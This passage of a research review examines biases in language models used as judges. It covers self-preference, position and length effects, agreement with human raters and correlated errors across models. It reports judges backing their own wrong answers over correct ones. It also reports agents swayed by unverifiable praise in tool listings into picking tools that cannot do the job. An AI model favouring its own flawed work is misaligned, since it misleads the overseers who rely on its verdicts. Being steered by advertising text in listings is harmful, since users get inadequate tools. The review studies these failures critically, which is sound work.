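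The eleven models may have learned from much the same material, in which case their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to eleven. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the models learned scientists' actual citation habits or came to share a view of how a citable paper reads. The experts' lack of agreement does not show that the models were wrong, because many of the papers may have been about equally worth citing, and one expert did much of the judging.

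Their results also suggest limits to the preference for AI prose. When the researchers added model-written papers to the pool, the models cited these 27–34% of the times they saw them, roughly the rate expected by chance. As real papers became scarcer, the models' average citation rate for them rose from 33% to 63%. The real papers may have been better, so this doesn't isolate the effect of style. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found that models split about evenly between human and GPT-4 versions of literary passages without attribution labels. The preference is strong for product listings but weak or absent elsewhere, so it doesn't look much like a general bias toward AI authors.

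### Choices with a wrong answer

Showing that a preference is mistaken requires choices where some options are plainly worse. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found such choices in the registries from which AI agents pick software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender. Providers write their own listings, so they can use them to advertise. Wang gave models a user's request and two listings, in both orders, and required them to call one of the tools. Some listings contained praise that couldn't be checked, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool".

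When the two tools were equally capable, combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's chance of being picked by 44 percentage points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini, both small models. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of the forecast grid, helped about as much as a single superlative. Order had a larger effect. When the listings were identical, the first tool's share of picks was about 72 points higher than the second's, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second slot in an exploratory test. So far, these results are open to the same doubt as the product experiment, because picking the praised tool leaves the user no worse off if both tools are equally good.

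Wang then applied the praise to a tool that could not do the job. One request was to email 120 recipients, but the praised tool could send to only 3, while its rival could send to 500. Picking the praised tool is an error regardless of what people would have picked. Across four applications with numeric limits, nano picked the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it. For mini, which Wang tested on two of the four, the rate rose from 0% to 21%. Neither model picked a tool that lacked the required region or language, with or without praise.

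Some of these errors are incompetence. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit half the time even without praise, perhaps because the units differed. Praise raised that to 80%. The first 50 points are a failure to compare sizes, and the 30 that praise added are bias in the narrow sense, because praise has no bearing on the task. Nano could usually read the limits when neither tool was praised, and it picked the capable tool in 84% of trials with ordinary prose. That fell to 49% when the inadequate tool was praised. It was 88% when the registry showed the limits as separate fields without sales text.

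Wang split the results by type of limit after seeing the data, and treats them as provisional until two raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claims. In three further applications held back until the analysis was fixed, praise raised nano's rate of wrong picks on numeric limits from 5% to 31%, while mini made no wrong picks. The error is real for nano, the smaller model, but less certain for mini.

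Wang's experiment shows that models err, but it doesn't show that people err less, because it tested no people and a hurried person might be swayed by the same adjectives. It also varied praise rather than authorship. Praise might explain the models' preference for AI-written product copy, but that is still a guess. It is a reasonable one, because one of the prompts in the 2024 preprint told the writing model to make its description "attractive to buyers". Counting the superlatives in the two sets of listings would be a simple first check.

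## Models judging their own answers when the right answer is known

The experiment on AI-written product listings had no answer key for which listing was better, so it had to measure models against people, who may be biased themselves. Mathematics, code and factual questions avoid this problem. Mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions have set answers, and a Python function can be run against tests. When a model compares its own answer with another model's on such a task, researchers can check whether each answer is correct, which gives them the independent estimate of ΔQ that the product experiment lacked.

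Żatuchin's analysis found little self-preference beyond models' shared preference for AI prose, but none of the choices in its data could be shown to be mistakes. When the right answer is known, a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one has clearly made a mistake, though the reason for it still has to be determined.

### Recognition or familiarity

Research on the question began with tasks that have no answer key. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

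The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to recognise their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models recognised their own work more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition, which suggests that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

Panickssery and colleagues say that this correlation does not prove a cause, but they tested some alternative explanations. They checked whether fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which would have justified the models' preference for them, and found that judges did not generally prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to those from the original models. In another test, they labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched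 to whichever summary carried their own name. On the other collection, and for Llama 2 on both, swapping the labels made no clear difference.

The study had no human ratings of the summaries. Its main evidence of self-preference is that two models give inconsistent probabilities when they compare their summaries. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 55% chance of being better than GPT-4's, at least one of them is wrong. But this can happen without either model recognising its own work. If one model favours brevity and the other favours detail, each will write the kind of summary it favours and prefer that kind when judging.

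Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested instead that judges favour their own text because it is predictable to them, or low in perplexity. If so, they would also favour text by others that was just as predictable. The researchers analysed 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. Most of the six open models they tested chose a reply more often the more predictable it was to them, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the predictable reply.

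Wataoka and colleagues could not test the explanation on GPT-4, which showed the most self-preference of the eight models they measured, because they had no access to its perplexity values. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other reply. The researchers take the 52-point difference as the size of the bias. This measure is a version of separation, with people's votes as the criterion.

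A faultless judge could produce a difference nearly as large if the votes contain mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's reply really is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters pick the worse reply one time in ten. They will then vote for the rival in 9 of the 10 pairs where it was better and 9 of the 90 where it was worse. A perfect judge would agree with the voters in only half of those 18 pairs, but in 81 of the other 82, so it would appear to have a self-preference of 49 points. In the actual data, people preferred GPT-4's reply 88% of the time, so GPT-4 was probably much better than most of its rivals and this problem could be serious.

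### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Checking answers against a key avoids the voters' mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of questions: the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMLU (a test of factual knowledge), and the Python programming tasks in MBPP+. The 11 judges were models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names, and could declare a tie.

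Chen and colleagues defined two measures, both using only the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly.

- The *legitimate self-preference ratio* is the share of the judge's votes for itself in which its own answer was the correct one.
- The *harmful self-preference propensity* is how often the judge votes for itself when its own answer is wrong and the opponent's is right.

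In terms of the earlier worked example, the legitimate ratio is the share of accepted items that are good, and the harmful propensity is the share of bad items that the evaluator accepts. An evaluator can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge on MATH500, chose its own answer in 55% of all comparisons. When only one answer was right, it picked that answer 92% of the time, and 97% of its votes for itself were correct. But when its own answer was wrong and its opponent's was right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time. Its overall accuracy was high because it was seldom wrong on a problem that its opponent had solved.

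The jump from 55% to 86% overstates the change in the judge's behaviour. The 55% includes problems that both models solved, where a tie is a sensible verdict. The 86% is an unweighted average over seven opponents. The judge chose its own wrong answer every time against the five weaker opponents, but 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A weak opponent rarely solves a problem that a strong judge gets wrong, so each of the 100% rates may be based on only a handful of problems.

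Across the 11 judges, models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. On mathematics and factual questions, the better solvers were also more likely to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with ability. It could also arise because the models' harmful propensities are measured on different questions. A strong model gets only the hardest or most misleading questions wrong, while a weak model also gets easy ones wrong and may see its mistake when shown the right answer.

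Letting the judge reason before voting reduced the harm. These are the harmful propensities for Qwen2.5-32B:

| | No reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning | Separate reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| MMLU | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| MBPP+ | 50% | 30% | 5% |

The first two columns give better evidence than the last that reasoning helps, because they compare the same model on the same answers. The reasoning model in the last column is a version of Qwen2.5-32B that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. It judged its own answers rather than those in the first two columns, and it got different questions wrong, which may explain some of the fall.

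For mathematics and factual questions, the prompt also asked the judges to assess the "quality" of the answers without mentioning correctness, so the question they answered differed slightly from the criterion. A judge could have preferred a clearly explained wrong answer to a correct one with almost no working. Most people would still call that a mistake on a mathematics problem, but it is different from failing to see that the answer is wrong.

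### Credit a judge gives itself and credit it withholds

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the arithmetic behind such results. Let Acc be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse. (LSP is not the legitimate ratio that Chen and colleagues use, which starts from the judge's votes instead of from the correct answers.)

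The judge's overall rate of voting for itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. An unbiased judge would vote for itself at the rate Acc, so the bias is the difference between the two rates. Rearranging gives

bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge votes for its own answer when it is worse, and the second is the share in which it votes against its own answer when it is better. Suppose a judge's answer is better 70% of the time, and it votes for itself 95% of the time when its answer is better and 80% when it is worse. The first term is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, and the second is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. The bias is the difference, 0.205, so the judge votes for itself about 20 percentage points more often than it should.

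A judge that chooses by coin toss can have the same bias without favouring its own answers. If its own answer is better only 30% of the time, it will still choose that answer half the time, and the formula gives 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.20. For a strong model, whose answer is better 70% of the time, coin tosses give a bias of −0.20, as if it were underrating its own answers. The formula measures how far the judge's votes are from the truth, which is a real error, but doesn't identify the cause.

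A judge's votes on its own wrong answers are especially hard to interpret, because they all concern questions the judge got wrong. It may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. It may also work through the problem again, repeat its mistake and conclude that its first answer was correct. In both cases it would also vote for a wrong answer it didn't write.

### Another model's wrong answer

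Roytburg and colleagues added a control that tests for this. They keep the question and the opponent's better answer the same, but replace the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model. If authorship matters, the judge should choose its own wrong answer more often than it chooses the substitute.

In the example above, the judge backs its own wrong answer 80% of the time. If it backs the substitute 70% of the time, only 0.10 of the 0.80 is specific to its own answer. The undeserved credit of 0.24 then splits into 0.21 that any wrong answer would have received and 0.03 specific to the judge's own. At most 3 of the 20 points of apparent bias could therefore be self-preference.

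Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Chen and Panickssery, in 37,448 comparisons. On average, it explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The abstract can be read to mean the opposite, because it attaches the 89.6% to the findings that remain statistically significant, but the introduction, conclusion and detailed results support the reading given here.

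The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the judge backed the substitute more often than its own answer. Averaging the probabilities gives a similar result. Excluding tests on news summaries, the average probability of a judge backing its own wrong answer was 39%, and subtracting the probability for the substitutes left only 5 percentage points. About half of the individual results stayed statistically significant.

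On MATH500, seven of the 11 judges chose the substitutes at least as often as their own wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 points more often than the substitutes, by this study's measure, which averages the probabilities behind the judge's votes. That estimate uses only 20 wrong answers, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. On MMLU, the difference was 19 points for the same model and 23 for Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models tended to show a larger difference, so the earlier finding that strong models favour their own answers still holds, but the effect is much smaller.

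Even the surplus may have little to do with authorship. Suppose the correct answer is 18, the judge's answer was 12 and the substitute's is 15. If the judge works the problem again and gets 12, it will back its own answer more firmly than the substitute because it agrees with it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the mathematics, code and factual questions, the surplus for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 13 points to 8, while that for Qwen2.5-32B stayed at about 12. These judges seem to prefer something about their own working as well as their own conclusion. It could be familiar phrasing, as Wataoka and colleagues would predict, and the control does not rule that out.

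Wrong answers are matched less closely on tasks without an answer key. For the news summaries, GPT-5 decided which summary was better, and GPT-4 chose its own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than losing substitutes from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. Those substitutes may have been better than GPT-4's losing summaries, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own work.

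The control also makes the benefit of reasoning less clear. Across five judges and three sets of questions with answer keys, the surplus was lower with step-by-step reasoning than without it in 11 of 15 comparisons, including all five on MMLU. But for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, it rose from −3 points to 18. The results with and without reasoning also cover different numbers of wrong answers, so the comparison is rough. Reasoning is probably more reliable at helping a judge find the right answer than at removing any preference for its own.

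### Accepting a correction

A judge might also show favouritism by rejecting valid corrections to its own work. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capitals or including a given word. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, and the program confirmed that a small edit would fix the draft without breaking anything else. The model then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, with its own draft in view. A model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

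Over 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to 2.7, so there is no sign that models defend their own drafts, although a modest effect in either direction remains possible. In individual model families, the difference ranged from 5 points more rejection by the model that wrote the draft to 28 points less. Most of that spread came from the choice of comparison model, since the rejection rate for models judging edits to their own drafts was between 14% and 18% in all four families, while the rate for comparison models ranged from 9% to 44%.

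This design deals with two weaknesses of other studies, because a program decides what counts as an improvement and the model judging the edits wrote the draft itself. But it is also an easy test of humility. An author can easily accept an edit that adds a missing word, and Guey and Bougault used four mid-range models because the best ones make too few mistakes of this kind. A model might accept such edits and still defend a faulty argument.

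### Favouring and disfavouring oneself

Most work that people give to model judges has no answer key, and newer studies have tried to control for quality in other ways. They have found some models favouring their own answers and others favouring their competitors'. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. They then asked each of the 20 models to choose between its own answer and another with nearly the same score. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others, and three showed almost no preference. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, which chose its own answer 31 points more often than the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which chose its own 23 points less often.

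The baseline was how often the same judge chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models. Subtracting it can't fully remove a judge's general preferences, such as a liking for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In the baseline, the designated answer is the longer one about half the time, so a preference for length averages out. If the judge writes long answers itself, that preference still adds to its votes for its own work. LongCat's 31 points may therefore reflect a preference it applies to all models' answers, and Claude's −23 may mean that it writes in a style it does not rate highly. Errors by the two scoring models would also affect the result, since nobody can look up the true quality of the answers.

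*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style altogether by having ten recent models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model picked 20 from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The models then scored one another's sets from 1 to 7, without knowing which model had chosen them. A simple statistical classifier could still identify the model behind a set half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance.

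The raw scores again differed in both directions, with Kimi K2.6 rating its own sets 1.09 points above the others, GPT-5.5 rating its own 0.86 above, and Grok 4.3 rating its own 0.67 below. But most of the other judges also gave Kimi's sets high scores. After adjusting for each judge's severity and for the quality of each model's sets as rated by all the judges together, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

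That estimate excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores. With them included, it was 0.18 and statistically significant. Excluding them is reasonable, because a judge that barely varies its scores can appear to favour its own work. If its own sets are poor, it still gives them the same high score as everything else, while other judges mark them down, and the difference looks like self-preference. Another analysis, which kept all ten judges but let self-preference vary between them, also found no significant average effect.

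Then the researchers told the judges who had made each set, sometimes falsely. The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "your own selection" than when labelled "another language model". Who had actually made the set had no detectable effect on its score. In a repeat of the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. Models can favour work labelled as their own. In the blind test, either they did not recognise their own choices or recognising them did not affect their judgements.

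### What a regression can miss

Spiliopoulou and colleagues devised a regression that estimates self-preference, γ, after adjusting for human ratings. The full version also accounts for *family bias*, a tendency to favour answers by related models from the same developer. Judges from the GPT and Claude families showed family bias, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Controlling for answer length barely changed the estimates.

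The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models' scores were so close that this could change their ranking. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about that much.

For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-preference was unusually high on logical correctness, which covers whether an answer is factually accurate. This is surprising because correctness leaves less room for taste than helpfulness does. The matched wrong answers suggest a simpler explanation. If a judge makes a factual mistake in its answer and makes the same mistake when scoring it, it will give the answer a high score while human annotators mark it down. This raises γ even if the judge would have given the same score to anyone else's answer with that mistake. Related models may well share mistakes, which would raise the estimate of family bias too.

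Adding human ratings can't separate these causes, because the ratings show only that the answer is worse than the judge's score suggests. To separate them, researchers would need to see how the judge scores the same mistake in another model's answer. Preventing judges from scoring their own answers isn't enough either. In *Who Judges Matters*, a 2026 study of panels of model judges, no judge scores its own output, but a judge can still belong to the same model family as those it scores.

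### Correcting the right fault

A model acting as a judge can wrongly favour its own answer for reasons other than having written it. It is still biased in the narrow sense, and an opponent with the right answer loses either way. But the reason for the error determines which correction will work.

Hiding the authors' names removes the label effect that Chae and colleagues found. It can't help when a model judges its own wrong answer to be correct, and the judges in Chen and colleagues' experiment never saw any names. Replacing the judge with another model helps only if the replacement can solve the problems the original got wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well a model performs a task before using it to judge that task. This is fairly easy in mathematics, but an employer who finds that a hiring model favours the CVs it wrote has no answer key to test it with.

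Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated self-preference from the judge's scores. That would work well for a judge that adds the same bonus to everything it writes. If the bonus comes from particular mistakes that the judge fails to notice, subtracting the average would correct the model's overall score but leave many individual scores wrong, because its correct answers would lose as many points as its mistakes.

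## Code summaries and commit messages on which human raters disagree

People who have no answer key, such as the employer with the hiring model, usually have to check a model against human ratings. The studies so far began from a suspicion that models judge worse than people, but in some studies that rely on ratings, a model has appeared to match or beat people.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, tested how well models judge commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in code. Six experienced developers scored 400 messages from 0 to 4 on how well they explained what had changed and why. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation with the developers' average of 0.65 for "what" and 0.78 for "why". Correlations between pairs of developers were similar, all above 0.6, and Zeng and colleagues took this similarity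 as a sign of "human-level proficiency".

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses these ratings and two other sets. One set, used in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), has three ratings for each of 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. The other has nine students' readability ratings of 124 Java snippets. In all three sets, a model can seem to judge better than people, at least on some items. He, Shan and colleagues trace this to two features of the comparison.

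### Pooled labels

Researchers usually combine the ratings of an item into a pooled label, such as the median, and treat it as the right answer. This is sensible, because one rater's slips tend to cancel another's. But it gives the model a steadier target than people get when researchers compare them only with each other. Here is an invented example with three raters and one model:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Median | Model |
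|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Summary B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Summary C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Summary D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose three raters and a model score four summaries, and each is one point off the raters' median on a different summary. Any two raters then differ by 0.5 points on average, and the model differs from each rater by the same amount, so it performs like an ordinary fourth rater. It looks twice as good as a person only if its average difference from the median, 0.25 points, is compared with the 0.5 points between two raters.

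Zeng et al. made this mismatched comparison by comparing GPT-4 with the average of six developers, but the developers with one another in pairs. He et al. instead hold out each rater in turn and compare that person with the median of the others. This held-out-human baseline compares people with nearly the same target as the model, but it needs at least four raters to work well. In the example, holding one out leaves only two, and the held-out rater still differs from their average by 0.5 points.

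### Sorting items by disagreement

An overall agreement figure mixes clear items with disputed ones, so *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed reporting them separately. In one of its tests, people and Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether one sentence follows from another. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Over all items, the model agreed with the majority label (0.72) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.70). On the most disputed items, the model scored 0.37 and people scored 0.04, while on unanimous items the model scored 0.83 and people scored 1.

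Sorting items by whether people agree on them can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose two people and a model are equally accurate. Each gives the right score 80% of the time, a score one point too high 10% of the time and a score one point too low 10% of the time, independently of the others. Any two of them then agree on 66% of items. On the items where the two people disagree, their agreement is 0% by definition, but the model matches the first person 43% of the time. On the remaining items, the people agree 100% of the time and the model matches them 78% of the time. The model seems better than people on disputed items and worse on clear ones, although all three are equally accurate.

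He and colleagues use two controls for this. The split-panel control divides six raters into two groups of three. One group's ratings determine which items count as disputed, and the other group's ratings supply the pooled label and the human baseline. The researchers repeat this for all 20 ways of choosing the sorting group. In the other control, one rater replaces the model as judge, and the remaining raters determine which items are disputed. If that rater also appears to beat the panel, sorting alone can explain a lead of that size.

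### People against old and new judges

The table gives alpha over all items in each set. The original judges are the models that did best in the earlier studies: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability.

| | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | People with each other | Held-out person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, adequacy | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
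| Python summaries, adequacy | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, "what" | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, "why" | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

On "why" and readability, the original judge beats people when people are compared only with each other. It does worse than the held-out person on both, though the gap on readability could be due to chance.

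The three raters gave three different adequacy scores to 91 of the code summaries. On these, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out person by 0.43 in both languages, but this doesn't necessarily show superhuman judgement. When a person acted as the judge, that person led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions.

On half of the commit messages, the developers' scores for "why" differed by two points or more. On these messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the developers' agreement with each other was 0.40. The held-out developer reached 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead of 0.06 was not significant. In the split-panel control, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 still had a small, significant lead of 0.07 when compared directly with individual developers, but sorting may have produced that too. For readability, only nine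 snippets were in the most disputed group, too few to conclude anything.

Sorting also exaggerates how badly models do on clear items, because people agree perfectly on those items by construction. He and colleagues checked this by holding out one developer and sorting the messages by the other five developers' ratings. The held-out developer's agreement on the clear messages then fell from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", and GPT-4's agreement was still significantly lower. In the same check for readability, Mistral Large's shortfall on the clearest snippets halved, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

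So the evidence that these models judge better than people mostly disappears. It is harder to say whether they judge worse. Alpha counts consistent severity as disagreement, so a judge that gave every message one point less than the panel would score poorly even if it ranked them all correctly. This may partly explain why GPT-4 reached 0.65 on "what" by rank correlation but only 0.41 by alpha. The developers also had more information, because they could open the project's repository while GPT-4 saw only the change itself. And before the main task they had all scored the same 50 commits and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to score, so a held-out developer had already learned the panel's conventions.

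The newer models did not do consistently better. Each agreed with the panel more closely than the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons, which also covered the conciseness and fluency of summaries. On the conciseness of Java summaries, GPT-5.5's agreement with the panel was −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo. The comparison favours the older models somewhat, because the earlier studies had picked them as the best of several on these same items. Still, GPT-5.5 is a far better programmer than GPT-4-turbo, so it would be surprising if it understood the functions less well. It may have a stricter or just a different idea of conciseness, and the ratings can't show whether that idea is better.

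### Agreement among models

If human ratings are this noisy, it is tempting to ask several models and trust them when they agree. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models scored each answer on whether it met the task's checkable requirements, whether the language was acceptable, and whether it contained hallucinations, meaning made-up content. These are the average correlations between pairs of judges:

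| | People with people | Models with models | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On task requirements, the models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other (88% of that level). On the other two rubrics, the models agreed with each other about as much as people did, but agreed with people only 58% and 66% as much. Comparing the models with the average of the three raters would have hidden some of this difference. On task requirements, it raises the models' correlation to 0.52, which looks better than the 0.47 between people.

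Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that models resemble people on factual rubrics but not on subjective ones. But they base this on only one factual rubric, and calling hallucination subjective is odd, since raters can often look up whether a statement is true. Perhaps the important difference is how easily a rater can check the answer.

Averaging several models helped, up to a point. On task requirements, two models were enough to match a held-out person. On acceptable language, the average of all five reached a correlation of about 0.38, compared with 0.43 for a held-out person, and the researchers project that an unlimited number of such models would reach about 0.40. (These correlations are converted from the reported angles.) For hallucinations, the projection falls short of a held-out person by only about 0.01. Both gaps are small, but averaging more models is not expected to close them.

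The likely reason is that models learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so they share habits and mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this costs. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had already labelled, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

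k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and φ at 0.391, that is 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and on 9.1% of these they were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

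Some of these shared errors might have occurred because the models applied "follows from" more strictly than the crowd did. But Kohli also found shared errors on 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test with fixed answers, where the nine models were worth 2.0 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step on the sentence pairs made their errors more alike.

Choosing models from different companies does little to make their judgements independent. Kohli's three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the correlation was strongest between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors.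 The five models' shared preference for GPT-4's product copy is therefore much weaker evidence of its quality than the agreement of five unrelated shoppers would be.

### Consistency, position and length

A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. When they repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988. Yet the order of the answers strongly affected both models' choices. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a judge unaffected by order would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen's rate differed from 50% by 19 percentage points, and Gemini's by 12.5.

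High consistency is to be expected here, because the researchers set the models to choose their most probable output each time. Repeating a judgement therefore does little to remove a position effect, because a model that favours one position will favour it again. The position effects were below 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, so they are avoidable.

Norman and colleagues also report that a preference for longer answers, a well-known fault of earlier model judges, has nearly vanished. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 models. They caution that they used one prompt and one measure of length, and switched off the models' built-in reasoning.

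Other work from 2026 makes this hard to accept as a general result. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the decided comparisons, and the correlation between length and verdict was 0.25. That alone doesn't show bias, since a longer summary may cover more of the article. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding answers without improving them. On a scale where 0 means no preference, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the padded answers by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answers at −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models tested picked it at least 88% of the time.

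All four of these models were also among Norman's 21, where the correlation was 0.001 for Llama and 0.003 for Gemini. It is suspicious that every value is so close to zero, because even an unbiased judge should prefer longer answers a little more often if they are sometimes more complete. One possible cause, though this is a guess, is that the verdict records the winning slot while the length difference keeps the original order, so swapping the answers cancels any real effect. The padding experiment is the better test, and in it the effect of length depends heavily on the model.

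### When the panel is wrong

Pooling six ratings removes much of the random noise but none of b_H, the bias that people share. The held-out person has the same bias as the rest of the panel, so a model without that bias will tend to score below the human baseline.

Suppose a summary states that a function returns a sorted list. Three raters find the summary clear and complete and unanimously give it 5. The model gives it 2 because the function never sorts anything. Every measure in He and colleagues' study would count this as a failure by the model.

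Human-Ceiling Agreement, the single score they propose for ranking judges, would penalize the model especially heavily. It places random scoring at 0 and human agreement at 1, and weights each item by how much closer the human scores are to one another than to random scores. If all five scores are equally common, an item that three people each scored 5 gets a weight of 2, because a random score is on average 2 points from theirs, and theirs are 0 points apart. An item scored 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, because those scores are on average further from one another than from random scores. The weighting sensibly ignores items on which the ratings carry little information, but it gives the most weight to unanimous items, including any on which all the raters made the same mistake.

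In CodeVisionary, several copies of a model score an item separately and then negotiate. The system scored above 1 on readability, at 1.13 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.28). He et al. rightly take this to mean that its ratings are close to the students', not that it judges readability better.

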